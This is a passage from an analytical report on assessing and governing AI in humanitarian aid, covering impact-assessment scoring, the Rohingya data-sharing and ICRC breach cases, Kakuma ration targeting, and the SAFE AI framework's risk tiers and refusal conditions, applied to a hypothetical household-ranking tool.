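For the household-ranking tool, the families' displacement and their dependence on aid would be obvious factors to flag. These factors would stay on the record even if the appeals line improved, because the families would still be displaced. In the Canadian assessment, however, the same improvement might help earn a deduction.

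The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a more general version in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of risks in context, a process for involving the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Evaluators consider how serious a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be undone and how likely it is. The method isn't legally binding and governments can adapt it, which makes it easier to adopt but harder to check.

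The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is mainly a guide for discussion. Officials, lawyers and technical staff discuss why they want the algorithm, what data it uses and how staff will use it. They then identify the rights it affects and debate whether its benefits justify interfering with them. This takes a lot of time and doesn't produce a total score. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommended coordinating assessments between public bodies, especially where several municipalities use the same algorithm, and clarifying how the FRAIA relates to the other assessments these bodies must do.

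### Keeping the score but limiting the damage

Scoring makes it harder for a department to call a system "moderate" because a minister is in a hurry. It also lets outsiders see which answers produced the risk level, whereas discussion-based methods give them less to check. The better response to the faults above is probably to keep the points but not let them alone determine the level.

A minimum level would do much of this. The Treasury Board could, for example, require any system that helps decide who gets food, shelter or medical care to start at Level III, whatever its total. All three versions of the household-ranking tool's score would then give the same result. The points could still raise a system to Level IV, but neither a gap in the team's knowledge nor a well-filled mitigation section could take it below III. The drawback is that some harmless systems would get too much scrutiny.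 A carelessly drafted rule could, for instance, cover a system that sorts applications for a clinic's parking permits.

An override would handle cases that the rules don't cover. A reviewer could raise the level and give reasons, but could lower it only with approval from outside the project, because the US experience shows how easily a system's class can drift downwards when the organisation that wants the system decides.

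Canada already has part of such a check. Its peer reviewers must begin by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, and a system needs peer review only at Level II or above. If wrong answers put a system at Level I, nobody outside the department has to review them. Reviewing a random sample of Level I systems every year would close much of that gap at modest cost.

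### What published assessments show

Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can see how the scoring works in practice. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning tool that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance claims. On an older version of the form, the tool had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It got no deduction, so its current score was also 30, and it was rated Level I.

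At Level I, the directive required no peer review and no notice. Yet one safeguard the department described was that officers would recalculate a file if the client inquired, and people who don't know that a system has handled their claim have less reason to inquire. Level I may still have been right, since the tool may do little more than put files in order, but the score made this safeguard look stronger than it was.

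The published assessments are a poor guide to how risky government AI is overall. Nearly half of them came from the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, so a count of systems at each risk level would largely describe visas and permits. The department told parliament that it had published seven by December 2023 (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *CIMM*, 2023). The government's first public register of AI systems also drew on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests that the assessments alone didn't fully cover the government's use of AI.

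Scores from different years are also hard to compare. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation. Johnson and Heidari mistakenly describe those figures as the maximum numbers of points. If specialists can misread the scale, a visa applicant is unlikely to work out what a score of 30 means.

A completed questionnaire can miss some of a system's harms. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIA for a system that sorts applications for temporary visas to Canada, along with its peer review, with Reddit discussions among applicants. The official documents described safeguards and limited impacts, while applicants pieced together how decisions were made by comparing their cases with other people's. Many of the AIA's questions have fixed answers, often yes or no, and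 Das and colleagues found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm done by waiting and uncertainty.

People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and their complaints can't show how much of a delay the sorting system caused. But the finding does reveal a limit of the questionnaire, which is that a harm no question covers adds nothing to the score, however the points are added up. The 2025 update added more detailed questions and more space to explain a system's impacts. That should help if departments use the space, though what they write there doesn't change the score.

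Other tools may never receive a score. Das and colleagues describe Chinook, which immigration officers have used since 2018 to view summaries of visa applications. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and sent generic refusals. The department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. That reply would not exempt Chinook under the current scope guide, because a summary that helps an officer judge eligibility counts as support for a decision. Chinook's age is a better argument for exemption, since a tool from 2018 needs an assessment only if the department has significantly modified it.

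## Why does the same system carry more risk in a humanitarian crisis?

Officials in the EU, the US and Canada wrote their AI rules for places with working courts and regulators, where people who lose one kind of help can sometimes find another. In a humanitarian crisis, much of this protection and alternative help is missing, so the same model with the same error rate can do far more harm. The best-documented cases of harm involve databases without AI, but an aid agency's AI system usually depends on the same kind of database and affects people in the same position.

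### People who need aid cannot freely refuse

Consent means little if a family thinks it could lose its food by refusing. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) point out that people in crises often give information because registration or access to services depends on it. These people also have little chance of foreseeing later uses of their information, such as linking one dataset to another.

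The registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether people agreed. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, and hundreds of thousands have fled to Bangladesh since 2016 to escape mass atrocities. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering them. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and the government issued a "Smart Card" that refugees needed for food, healthcare and other services.

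Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 of the refugees. All but one said that UNHCR staff had told them to register to get aid, and had not mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar. The remaining man said he was asked about sharing, but thought he would lose the card if he refused. One of the other 23 found out when he read his receipt, on which someone had ticked "yes" to sharing without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

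UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. According to UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), staff asked separately for consent to share data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's answer at least twice and explained in the refugees' own languages that refusing would not affect their aid. But the agency conceded to Human Rights Watch that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

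The 24 refugees were not representative of the camps, since 21 of them were on lists of people whom Myanmar had cleared for return. Still, UNHCR could have settled much of the argument by publishing how many families refused. It said only that the vast majority had agreed. If almost no one refused to share their data with the government they had fled, the refugees may not have felt free to refuse.

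An evaluator should give little weight to a consent form if people sign it at the desk where staff decide whether they get food. If some people have refused and still received aid, that is better evidence that consent was voluntary.

### Data can reach a party to the conflict

By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar had cleared about 42,000. Human Rights Watch spoke to 21 of the cleared refugees, and all of them had gone into hiding in other camps because they feared a forced return.

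UNHCR said it had not helped draw up the lists, but confirmed that their data from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration. It saw the registration as a way to protect the refugees' right to return, because most had no papers proving where they came from. It also said its monitoring had found no harm to anyone. Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees back by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings.

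The danger remained because nobody could take the names back, and a data-sharing decision that looks defensible under one government may look very different under the next. Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021. In April 2025, the government confirmed that 180,000 people on the list were eligible to return, according to DW.

UNHCR's policy required a full data protection impact assessment before a transfer like this, but the agency carried out several smaller risk assessments instead. Human Rights Watch's most serious criticism is that the agency apparently did not consider earlier forced returns from Bangladesh, in the 1970s and 1990s, in these assessments. A technical review of the database would also have missed this history.

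Data can also leak without anyone agreeing to share it. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. The data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

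ICRC (2022) later explained that the hackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a critical flaw that the organisation had not patched in time. The organisation took 70 days to discover them. The data was encrypted, but the hackers could read it by posing as legitimate users. The organisation presumed that they had copied the data, although it did not know of anyone publishing or selling it. It could not establish who the hackers were.

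The ICRC took the servers offline, added stronger login checks, and had outside testers try to break in before relaunching them. Staff contacted the people affected by phone and letter, and travelled to some remote communities to tell them in person. The response was unusually frank and thorough, and the ICRC already had several layers of security. A small local charity with a similar register would probably have had less protection and might never have noticed the break-in.

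AI adds to the problem in two ways. As Vinck and Pham note, encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a model has to work on readable data. A model also creates new information. An armed group could use the household-ranking tool's register to find out where 40,000 families live, and the ranking to find out which of them are most desperate.

### Displacement makes training data out of date

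A model that predicts need relies on past patterns, and many of those no longer hold once people flee. Suppose the household-ranking tool's model learned before the fighting that families with cattle needed less help. Many of those families have since fled without their herds, but the register still lists the animals. The model would rank these families too low, and its scores would still look normal.

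McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAFE AI*, a governance framework for humanitarian organisations, that a mass displacement can "silently invalidate" a model's training data. The software may not report this, so after each large movement of people, someone has to visit a sample of families and compare their circumstances with the model's scores.

Current data is also often missing. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2026) estimates that 68 percent of crisis data was available and up to date across 22 humanitarian operations, down from 74 percent a year earlier. The centre calls the fall marginal, which is fair given how deeply donors had cut funding. But how well a model works depends heavily on which places the missing third would have described.

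*What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes forecasting tools that combined data on conflict, displacement, food and the environment to compare regions. In several cases, the areas with the weakest data were also among the most vulnerable, and their risk scores were sometimes lower than conditions on the ground suggested. Analysts who knew about the problem marked those areas for closer review. Without that step, an agency could send less help to a district because fighting had kept the agency's survey teams out.

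### Models can miss what people say indirectly

Language models generally perform worse in languages with little written text to learn from, and many people in crises speak such languages. In an evaluation by Vinck and Pham, language models also did reasonably well with needs that people stated directly, such as food or shelter, but less well where culture, fear or stigma shaped the answer, as with discrimination or physical safety.

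A woman in a camp might tell an interviewer that she no longer fetches water after dark. A model could record this as a water shortage, while a local caseworker would suspect that she fears assault. If this happened often, the agency's figures would show that the camp needed more taps but had no particular problem with violence.

Errors can also build up when an agency uses AI to transcribe an interview, translate it, summarise it, label it and rank the case. If each of the five steps preserved the meaning of 95 percent of answers, and the errors were independent, only about 77 percent would come through intact (0.95⁵). Vinck and Pham give no error rates for their own evaluation, so an agency would have to run its own tests for each kind of need and each language.

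### Few courts or regulators are within reach

The Dutch benefits scandal went on for years, but the families had a data protection authority, a parliament and journalists who could eventually force the government to act. Refugees usually can't vote where they live, and few can pay a lawyer. UN agencies also have broad immunity from national courts. Refugees therefore have to rely on an agency's internal rules for much of the protection that the law provides elsewhere, and often nobody outside the agency can enforce those rules.

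UNHCR's written data protection policy was quite strict, but a former senior staff member told Human Rights Watch that the agency had no procedures to enforce it and generally did not carry out the required impact assessments. This account comes from one unnamed person, though it fits what happened in Bangladesh. Refugees there could hardly have challenged the terms of the data-sharing agreement, because they were unable to read it. When Human Rights Watch asked for the agreement, UNHCR said it needed the Bangladeshi government's permission to release it, and the government had not replied by the time of publication.

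### Suppliers can compromise neutrality and independence

Aid agencies can work in a war partly because the warring sides accept them as neutral. A technology supplier can put that acceptance at risk by also working for one of the armies. Suppose the company that hosts the household register also sells targeting software to one army. The company may keep the two businesses apart, but a commander on the other side can't check this and may stop the agency's trucks.

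An agency may not know that it is using a supplier's AI. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) draws on 70 interviews for the digital rights group Access Now. Coppi found that AI and other algorithmic features mostly enter aid organisations through updates and add-ons to products they already have. An agency that carefully assessed its database software three years ago could now be running a model that nobody has assessed. Coppi also reports that technology companies are replacing their human rights commitments with sales pitches aimed at defence customers.

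Coppi considers it safest for agencies to lead their own development, using open-source systems and trusted outside providers, but he concedes that most can't afford to in the near future. Designing its own tools also doesn't end an agency's dependence on outside organisations. The International Rescue Committee, a large aid organisation, designs its own AI agents with computing power, tools and technical support that Google.org, Cisco, Anthropic and other supporters have helped to provide.

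### Four principles as questions about an AI system

Humanitarian organisations have long worked by four principles: humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. ICRC's *How AI learns and what it misses* (2025) describes them as operational foundations because they help agencies gain access and trust. It warns that biased training data can undermine the principles without anyone noticing. McElhinney and colleagues use the principles as practical tests, which an evaluator could phrase as the following questions.

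| Principle | What it requires | Question about an AI system | The household-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Save lives, relieve suffering and protect dignity | What happens to a person if the system is wrong, and who will notice? | A family in need may get nothing, and staff who see only the approved list won't notice |
| Impartiality | Help people according to need alone, the most urgent first | Does the system overlook anyone because of language, missing data or a detail that stands in for ethnicity? | Nobody knows until staff compare the ranking with visits to families in each group |
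| Neutrality | Take no side in the fighting or in political, racial, religious or ideological disputes | Could the data, the hosting or the supplier help one side, or appear to? | It depends on who hosts the register and who else they work for |
| Independence | Stay free of control by political, economic or military interests | Can the agency pause, change or drop the system on its own authority? | It depends on the contract, and on whether staff could choose households without the model |

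Reducing one risk can increase another. To check that the ranking treats an ethnic minority fairly, the agency needs to know which families belong to that minority. In an ethnic conflict, this may be the most dangerous information a register could contain. The agency could instead collect ethnicity from a small sample of volunteers, store it separately and delete it after the test. The result would be less precise, but a leak would expose a few hundred families instead of 40,000.

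### How funding cuts push agencies towards AI

Vinck and Pham, in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, call AI the "technology of humanitarian austerity" because it promises efficiency to organisations that must do more with less. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports that humanitarian crises affect nearly 240 million people while aid is falling.

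Funding cuts make AI both more attractive and more dangerous. An agency with less money has to choose between families more strictly, so it has more use for a ranking. It also has fewer staff to visit those families, check the ranking or answer the appeals line.

Aid workers have adopted AI faster than their employers have written policies for it. In a January 2026 survey of 1,729 aid practitioners, 95 percent had used AI tools for work, but fewer than one in four had a formal AI policy in place, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026). People who already use AI may have been more likely to respond, so the 95 percent figure could be too high. Even so, there is often no rule against a caseworker pasting a family's story into a public chatbot.

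### The closest real case, and the lack of a record on AI

A funding shortage in Kenya's refugee camps led to a selection much like the one in the household-ranking example. The World Food Programme (WFP) said that by mid-2025 it had cut rations to 32 percent of the minimum food basket, the lowest level ever in its refugee operation there. In August it stopped giving everyone the same amount. Households classed as highly vulnerable were to get 40 percent of the recommended minimum, those with a limited ability to meet their needs 20 percent, and the two less vulnerable categories no rations, as allAfrica's *Refugee Entrepreneurs in Kenya's Kakuma Camp Struggle to Survive Aid Cuts* reported. Tens of thousands of people in Kakuma camp lost their assistance, according to an article summarised by the Refugee Studies Centre at Oxford.

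WFP and UNHCR had refined the categories with data from a social registry (WFP, 2025). In Daily Nation's *Refugees in Kakuma document hunger, survival as aid cuts bite* (2025), one refugee said that many people were in the wrong category and that nobody had corrected the mistakes. In an update after the change, WFP (2025) reported that an appeals process had moved some households into more vulnerable categories and that the agency planned an extra distribution in September to include them. Both accounts may be true. Appeals evidently worked for some families, but a family that should have had food in August still had to wait.

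None of these accounts attributes the sorting to AI. There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI system itself harmed people who depended on aid. *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba, 2026) also found relatively few public examples of states relying extensively on AI for such work.

That is only mild reassurance, because a family that gets no aid seldom learns whether a model played a part and so can't report an AI error. Kakuma shows that sorting households can cause serious hardship and disputed errors even without AI, and a model could repeat the same errors faster and with less explanation.

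### What is missing

*The governance gap in humanitarian AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, March 2026) argues that the humanitarian sector has no shared way of governing AI, and that separate agency policies can't make up for this. Even the most capable agency can't independently verify its own claims, and it may be unable to inspect a system it has bought.

They call for independent assurance, in which an outside body tests systems for the failures that matter most in crises. Agencies would have to be open about a system before deploying it and provide human oversight in proportion to its risk. People would have a right to know when AI is influencing a decision about them and how to challenge that decision. Their SAFE AI framework, which sorts uses into three risk tiers, is a first step, but the independent audits are only planned.

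The case for outside checks is strong. In the Rohingya dispute, an independent assessor could have sat in on registration interviews in 2018 and reported what staff said, instead of leaving UNHCR and Human Rights Watch to argue about it three years later.

One argument for a shared standard, suggested by McElhinney and colleagues, is that after a failure the question would shift from "Why did you do this?" to "Did you follow the standard?" This would encourage nervous agencies to try useful tools. But a family wrongly left off a list still deserves an explanation, and an agency that followed the standard might feel less need to give one.

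After the breach, the ICRC said it was working on a call to states and others to protect humanitarian organisations online as they do offline, a protection no agency can provide alone. The ICRC also has an AI policy based on humanitarian principles. Vinck and Pham consider it a practical framework, but they also want enforceable legal duties, for example to delete data and to limit harm after an incident. UNHCR's experience in Bangladesh supports them, because the agency already had a suitable policy but nobody could make it comply.

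### The cost of waiting

Delaying an AI system can also kill people. *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (Geo News, 2026) reports that UN agencies are testing AI to reach dangerous areas and track displacement. If these tools work, each month of delay leaves some people without help they could have received. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, argues that humanitarian organisations should be among AI's strongest advocates as well as its biggest sceptics, provided they insist on evidence, oversight and strict safeguards.

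Flood warning in Bangladesh is a good example of what AI can add. In a project that Utkar describes, developers combined past rainfall records with floodplain maps and trained a model to recognise when rainfall began to resemble the conditions before earlier floods. The model flagged districts where the risk was rising above the seasonal norm, though it didn't predict how deep the water would be. In some instances, these warnings brought planning discussions forward by several days.

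Several days' warning is enough time to move supplies before the roads flood. Utkar works for Omdena, the company behind the project, and gives no estimate of lives or property saved. Rainfall stations were unevenly spread, and the model's confidence fell when the weather differed from past patterns, which may be when a warning matters most. Teams still needed people who knew how the local rivers behaved.

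A reliable forecast could trigger early action that reaches many people. During Kenya's short rains season in 2025, WFP sent drought warnings to 460,000 people and gave 64,600 people cash in advance, though it doesn't credit AI with this.

The International Rescue Committee's early AI pilots raised staff productivity by nearly 70 percent, but their output met the organisation's quality standards only about 75 percent of the time. The organisation therefore had staff review answers before sharing them, and concluded that a system should respond to people directly only when it has proved reliable.

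Those unsatisfactory drafts are perhaps the closest thing to a documented near miss. They also show that an agency can make limited use of AI. The International Rescue Committee has since piloted AI agents in eight countries, and it admits that "the jury is still out" on whether its current programmes will have the effect it hopes for.

Telling staff not to use AI would probably fail, because they would keep using public chatbots and stop mentioning it. Vinck and Pham argue that asking people under pressure to give up useful tools, without offering a safe alternative, only shifts the responsibility onto them.

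The argument for speed is stronger for flood alerts than for ranking households. A false flood alarm wastes some of a team's time, and a missed flood leaves the team no worse off than before, as long as people keep watching the rivers. When the household-ranking tool makes mistakes, other families lose their places. Faster selection gets money to families sooner, but it doesn't create more places.

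Refusing to rank anyone could also leave households with too little to live on. If the agency divided its money equally among the 40,000 households, each would get a quarter of the planned amount. It would be quicker and safer to pay the clearest cases at once under a simple published rule, such as one covering families with no shelter and a child under five. If 4,000 households qualified, they could buy food while staff tested the ranking, and only the other 6,000 payments would have to wait.

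## How do humanitarian organisations assign a risk tier, and when should they refuse?

In May 2026, CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory published SAFE AI, a framework that helps aid agencies sort uses of AI into risk tiers and decide when not to use AI at all. CDAC Network is an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, and the founder of Humanitarian AI Advisory used to be chief AI architect at Microsoft Philanthropies. The UK foreign ministry funded the work. It also hosted a soft launch for about 90 people in March 2025, according to ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable*. The framework changed a good deal before publication.

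*A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026, version 1.1) is voluntary, so an agency that follows it takes on no new legal duty and gets no certificate. A team using it begins by stating the problem in plain language, without mentioning AI. If it can't, or if the problem doesn't appear in any existing assessment of people's needs, the team isn't ready to go on. The household-ranking tool passes this step easily, because "we can help 10,000 of 40,000 households and must find those in greatest need" is a real problem whether or not anyone uses a model.

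### Five factors and three tiers

The team then gives the use case a provisional tier, based on five factors:

- how much the system influences decisions about people
- whether affected people use it themselves or only staff do
- what harm its generated content could do, including how people might react to it
- what an error or a data leak would cost
- how sensitive the setting is, for example because of conflict, displacement or poor humanitarian access

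The team doesn't add up points, so it can't offset a terrible answer with several good ones, as it can in the Canadian questionnaire. The factors also have no weights, so the team has to decide how much each one matters.

| Tier | Kind of use | Typical time | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: baseline | Mainly internal, advisory and easy to reverse, with no direct influence on decisions about people | 1 to 2 days | Complete the first part of an impact assessment and a short transparency card |
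| 2: enhanced | Shapes priorities, targeting or operations, with human oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Complete the full assessment and card, test the system, and involve affected people in parts of the design |
| 3: high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information; community-facing or automated at scale; high cost of error | Varies, and continues during use | Do everything in Tier 2, make full co-design mandatory, keep monitoring, and probably hire independent specialists |

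The transparency card is a running record of what the agency decided, why, and who was responsible. Co-design means that affected people share in decisions about the system, rather than only commenting as they would in an ordinary consultation. The paperwork for Tiers 2 and 3 is almost the same, so the main change for an agency moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3 is that it gives up some control.

### One technology in two tiers

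McElhinney and colleagues use translation to show why the technology alone can't determine the tier. Using AI to translate a report into a language a staff member can read is generally in the lowest tier. Live translation of speech during medical triage uses similar technology, but a mistake there can kill someone.

| Factor | Translating a report | Live translation in triage | Household-ranking tool |
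|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on decisions | Low, if staff read it for background | High, because a nurse acts on it at once | High, because it orders the families |
| Who uses it | Staff | Staff and patients | Staff |
| Generated content | An awkward sentence | A missing "not" could reverse a symptom | Only a list, though people may react badly to it |
| Cost of error | Usually low, and staff can check again | Possibly a death | A family in need may get nothing |
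| Setting | An office | A medical emergency | Displacement |
| Likely tier | 1 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

The report translation software stays in Tier 1 only while staff use the translations for background. If a manager starts using them to choose which villages get food, the same software is shaping operational decisions and belongs in at least Tier 2.

People can also react violently to a list. allAfrica's *Cut to the Bone* reports that WFP's plan to sort refugee households in Kenya's camps, under which about a third of refugees would get no food aid, set off violent protests. An evaluator who counts only text and images as "generated content" would miss this danger.

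### Which tier does the household-ranking tool belong in?

There is a reasonable case for Tier 2 because the tool shapes targeting, which is one of that tier's examples, and a staff member approves the list.

The tool arguably belongs in Tier 3 because a family's place on the list determines whether it gets help, and a wrong ranking could do great harm. But families don't use the tool, and a ranking with human approval may not count as "automated at scale". McElhinney and colleagues don't specify whether a system must match the whole Tier 3 description or only part of it. Elsewhere they list eligibility and targeting among the uses that directly affect people and need full co-design, so targeting appears on both sides of the boundary.

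Their rule is to apply the higher tier in such cases, so the tool goes into Tier 3. The staff member's approval doesn't lower the tier. The agency would have to involve the families before launch, keep monitoring the ranking and probably pay for outside help.

Choosing the higher tier when in doubt is a sound rule, since too much checking usually does less harm than too little, but it applies only if somebody admits doubt. A project manager with a deadline could declare that the tool is plainly Tier 2 because a person approves the list. An agency could prevent this by counting a single reasoned objection from a caseworker or community representative as enough doubt to move a system up a tier.

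A local charity with six staff may also drop a useful tool because it can't afford the Tier 3 checks. McElhinney and colleagues intend the requirements to depend on the risk, not the size of the organisation. They are right about the principle, since a family overlooked by a small charity is in as much danger as one overlooked by a large charity. Donors who want local charities to use AI will therefore have to pay for the checks.

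### Six reasons to refuse

A risk tier determines how much checking a system needs, but some systems should not go ahead even with the most thorough checks. McElhinney and colleagues list six conditions, and an agency should pause, redesign or stop if any of them applies and can't be mitigated.

| Condition | Does it apply to the household-ranking tool? | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| People have no meaningful redress | Partly: there is a phone line, but the money may be gone before an appeal succeeds | Hold places in reserve and take appeals in person as well |
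| Nobody is clearly accountable | Probably: one person approves the list, but nobody is known to have the power to stop the tool | Name a senior person with that power |
| The agency reuses data in ways people wouldn't expect | Probably: families registered to get help, not to have a model compare them | Explain the new use and let people object without penalty |
| The system has a disproportionate impact on people who can't opt out | Yes, if a family that refuses gets nothing | Offer an assessment by a caseworker |
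| Automation replaces essential human judgement | Probably: nobody can compare 40,000 files by hand | Have caseworkers visit borderline families and a sample of low-ranked ones |
| Pressure is the main reason for using AI | Unknown: there is no evidence that the model chooses better than a simple rule | Compare the two, and drop the model if it does no better |

Accountability is the easiest to fix, because a director can name someone responsible in an afternoon. Redress takes money. Suppose one in ten of the households selected shouldn't be there, and half of those wrongly left out appeal and win. If the agency filled all 10,000 places at once, 1,000 households would be wrongly left out and 500 would win their appeals. But a reserve of 500 places would be too small, because holding places back keeps more deserving households off the first list. The agency would need to reserve about 910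 places. With the other 9,090 filled, about 1,820 households would be wrongly left out and about 910 would win their appeals.

An agency is unlikely to welcome this, because nearly a tenth of the money would sit unspent while families were hungry. An early deadline for appeals could shorten the wait, but the families who are hardest to reach would be the most likely to miss it.

McElhinney and colleagues treat training or running an AI system on data that people gave for a service as a new use of that data, which requires telling those people again. That is right for this tool, even though the families gave their details to get aid and the agency is using them to distribute it. A mother who reports that her eldest son has found work expects the agency to update a file. She might not expect a model to move her below 3,000 other families because of it.

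The last condition concerns the agency's motive for using AI, which no safeguard can fix. McElhinney and colleagues want agencies to be suspicious when the main reason is urgency, cost or a donor's expectations and there is no clear evidence that affected people will be better off. This could be unfair to an agency short of money. If a model chose as well as caseworkers do and saved 2,000 hours of work, the agency could spend the savings on aid, which would be better for the families. But the savings have to be real, and one practitioner quoted by McElhinney and colleagues warned that costs are usually very high at first and that any benefits come later.

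Budget cuts can also force an agency to ration aid without making AI necessary. Yahya (2025), a refugee and researcher who has lived in Kakuma camp for more than a decade, writes in *Rethinking refugee differentiated assistance model* that the camp's new ration system was a response to budget cuts and to a growing push for refugees to support themselves. An agency in that position has to choose between families, but it could use a published rule instead of AI.

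On the facts given, an evaluator should pause the household-ranking tool, because late appeals would leave some families with no remedy and nothing yet shows that the model is better than a simpler rule. The agency could fix the first problem by reserving places, and a comparison with caseworkers' visits might settle the second. If the model did no better than the rule, the agency should refuse it. McElhinney and colleagues count refusal as a legitimate result, and they advise recording the reasons, the alternative and what would have to change before the agency considered AI again. This record also protects staff when another supplier approaches them.

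### What if people cannot opt out?

Taken strictly, the condition about people who can't opt out would rule out most AI that directly affects people in a crisis. Most Tier 3 systems affect access to aid, and people who depend on aid can seldom opt out. McElhinney and colleagues can't have intended to exclude these systems, because they wrote detailed requirements for Tier 3.

It would also rule out a lot of ordinary aid work if agencies applied it to systems without AI. The Tech Policy Press commentary *The democratic deficit in AI humanitarian systems* reports that many refugees in Uganda's Bidi Bidi settlement felt compelled to give WFP their biometric data to get food.

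The words "disproportionate" and "cannot be mitigated" allow a more workable reading, in which an evaluator compares what the system would do to people with what would happen to them without it. People living in a district that a flood model covers can't opt out of it, but warning one family doesn't move another down a list. The household-ranking tool moves some families down when it moves others up, so the agency needs a much better reason to make it compulsory.

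This looser reading is easy to abuse, because an agency can nearly always claim that the alternative is worse. A good way to test that claim is to offer people the alternative. Suppose 5 percent of the households, or 2,000, ask a caseworker to assess them instead. The agency could reserve 5 percent of the places, or 500, for them. At half an hour per household, the interviews would take five caseworkers five weeks. If half of all households asked, the same team would need 50 weeks, and the agency would have learned that the families don't trust its model.

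The separate places matter because few families would dare to opt out if they then had to compete for the places left after the model's allocation. The agency could then mistake the other families' silence for consent.

### What affected people can add as evidence

Many organisations promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person takes part in or supervises what the AI does. CDAC Network's *Community-in-the-loop* points out that this human could be a technical adviser at headquarters. CDAC wants the people a system affects also to take part in its design, use and oversight.

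One argument for this is that people have a right to a say in what governs their lives. McElhinney and colleagues accept that argument and add that affected people supply evidence an agency can't produce by itself. Their examples are mistakes in local languages, families who drop off lists for reasons visible only at household level, and wrong assumptions about who has documents.

The household-ranking tool could easily have a fault of this kind. Suppose widows in one district customarily register under a brother-in-law. The register shows a large household headed by a working man, and the model ranks it low. The widow and her children, who eat separately, don't appear as a household. A few women from the district could explain this in a minute, but no test on the register would reveal it, because the register is wrong.

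Such evidence can reliably show that a problem exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the problem is. After the women's warning, the agency would still have to visit a sample of large households and count how many are affected. Participants also have their own interests. With only 10,000 places, a camp leader may sincerely favour criteria that happen to suit his relatives, so the agency has to hear from people who would lose out under those criteria.

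*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the agency talk to people before it presents AI as an option, explain how AI works and where it fails, and pay participants for their time. The agency and participants should agree on red lines, things the system must never do. During testing, speakers of the local languages should look for errors such as dropped negations, and the agency should treat their reports as evidence when deciding whether to proceed. Concerns that can't be resolved count against launching the system.

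One suggested red line is to keep AI outputs out of life-altering decisions. If the displaced families chose this red line, they would probably rule out the household-ranking tool, even if the agency had dealt with all six refusal conditions.

It is less clear whether the agency would have to obey. McElhinney and colleagues describe consulting people without giving them real power to decide as "participation washing", and treat it as a failure of governance. For systems in use, they refer in one place to communities' authority to make the agency pause or stop, and in another to authority to trigger a review. They also tell agencies to define how much control communities have and to be clear about which decisions the agency can't share, but an agency could do both and still share very little.

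Vinck and Pham argue that workshops and validation exercises are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, the supplier and the acceptable level of risk. This is a fair criticism of any framework that lets the agency decide how much power people have. For the household-ranking tool, the agency could respond by promising in writing, before the first meeting, to use a published rule instead if the families' representatives reject the model.

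Davies (2025), in *SAFE AI Roundtable*, told the launch event that involving a few people with relevant experience and proper support in decisions may matter more than reaching large numbers. As a test, Davies suggested that if the people meant to benefit from a change can't describe it, their participation may not have meant much.

### The fieldwork in Kakuma and Kalobeyei

The project tried out some of these ideas in December 2024 in Kakuma Refugee Camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei Settlement in Kenya. CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya, a media organisation with long experience in the camp, held structured focus groups with 193 people. Local facilitators whom the two organisations had trained led the groups. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls this work the first documented effort to involve refugee communities in designing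 and governing AI.

The main finding was that unequal power, rather than people's unfamiliarity with AI, made participation hollow. Power was unequal between aid givers and recipients, and between technical experts and people who know the camp from living there. Agencies had sometimes ignored residents' views after consulting them. Participants still wanted a part in the decisions because, as one put it, "we refugees are the ones affected". Another wanted AI to follow the community's own cultural guidelines.

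If the researchers are right, an agency can't solve the problem with a training session on how AI works. It would have to change who decides, which most agencies will find harder.

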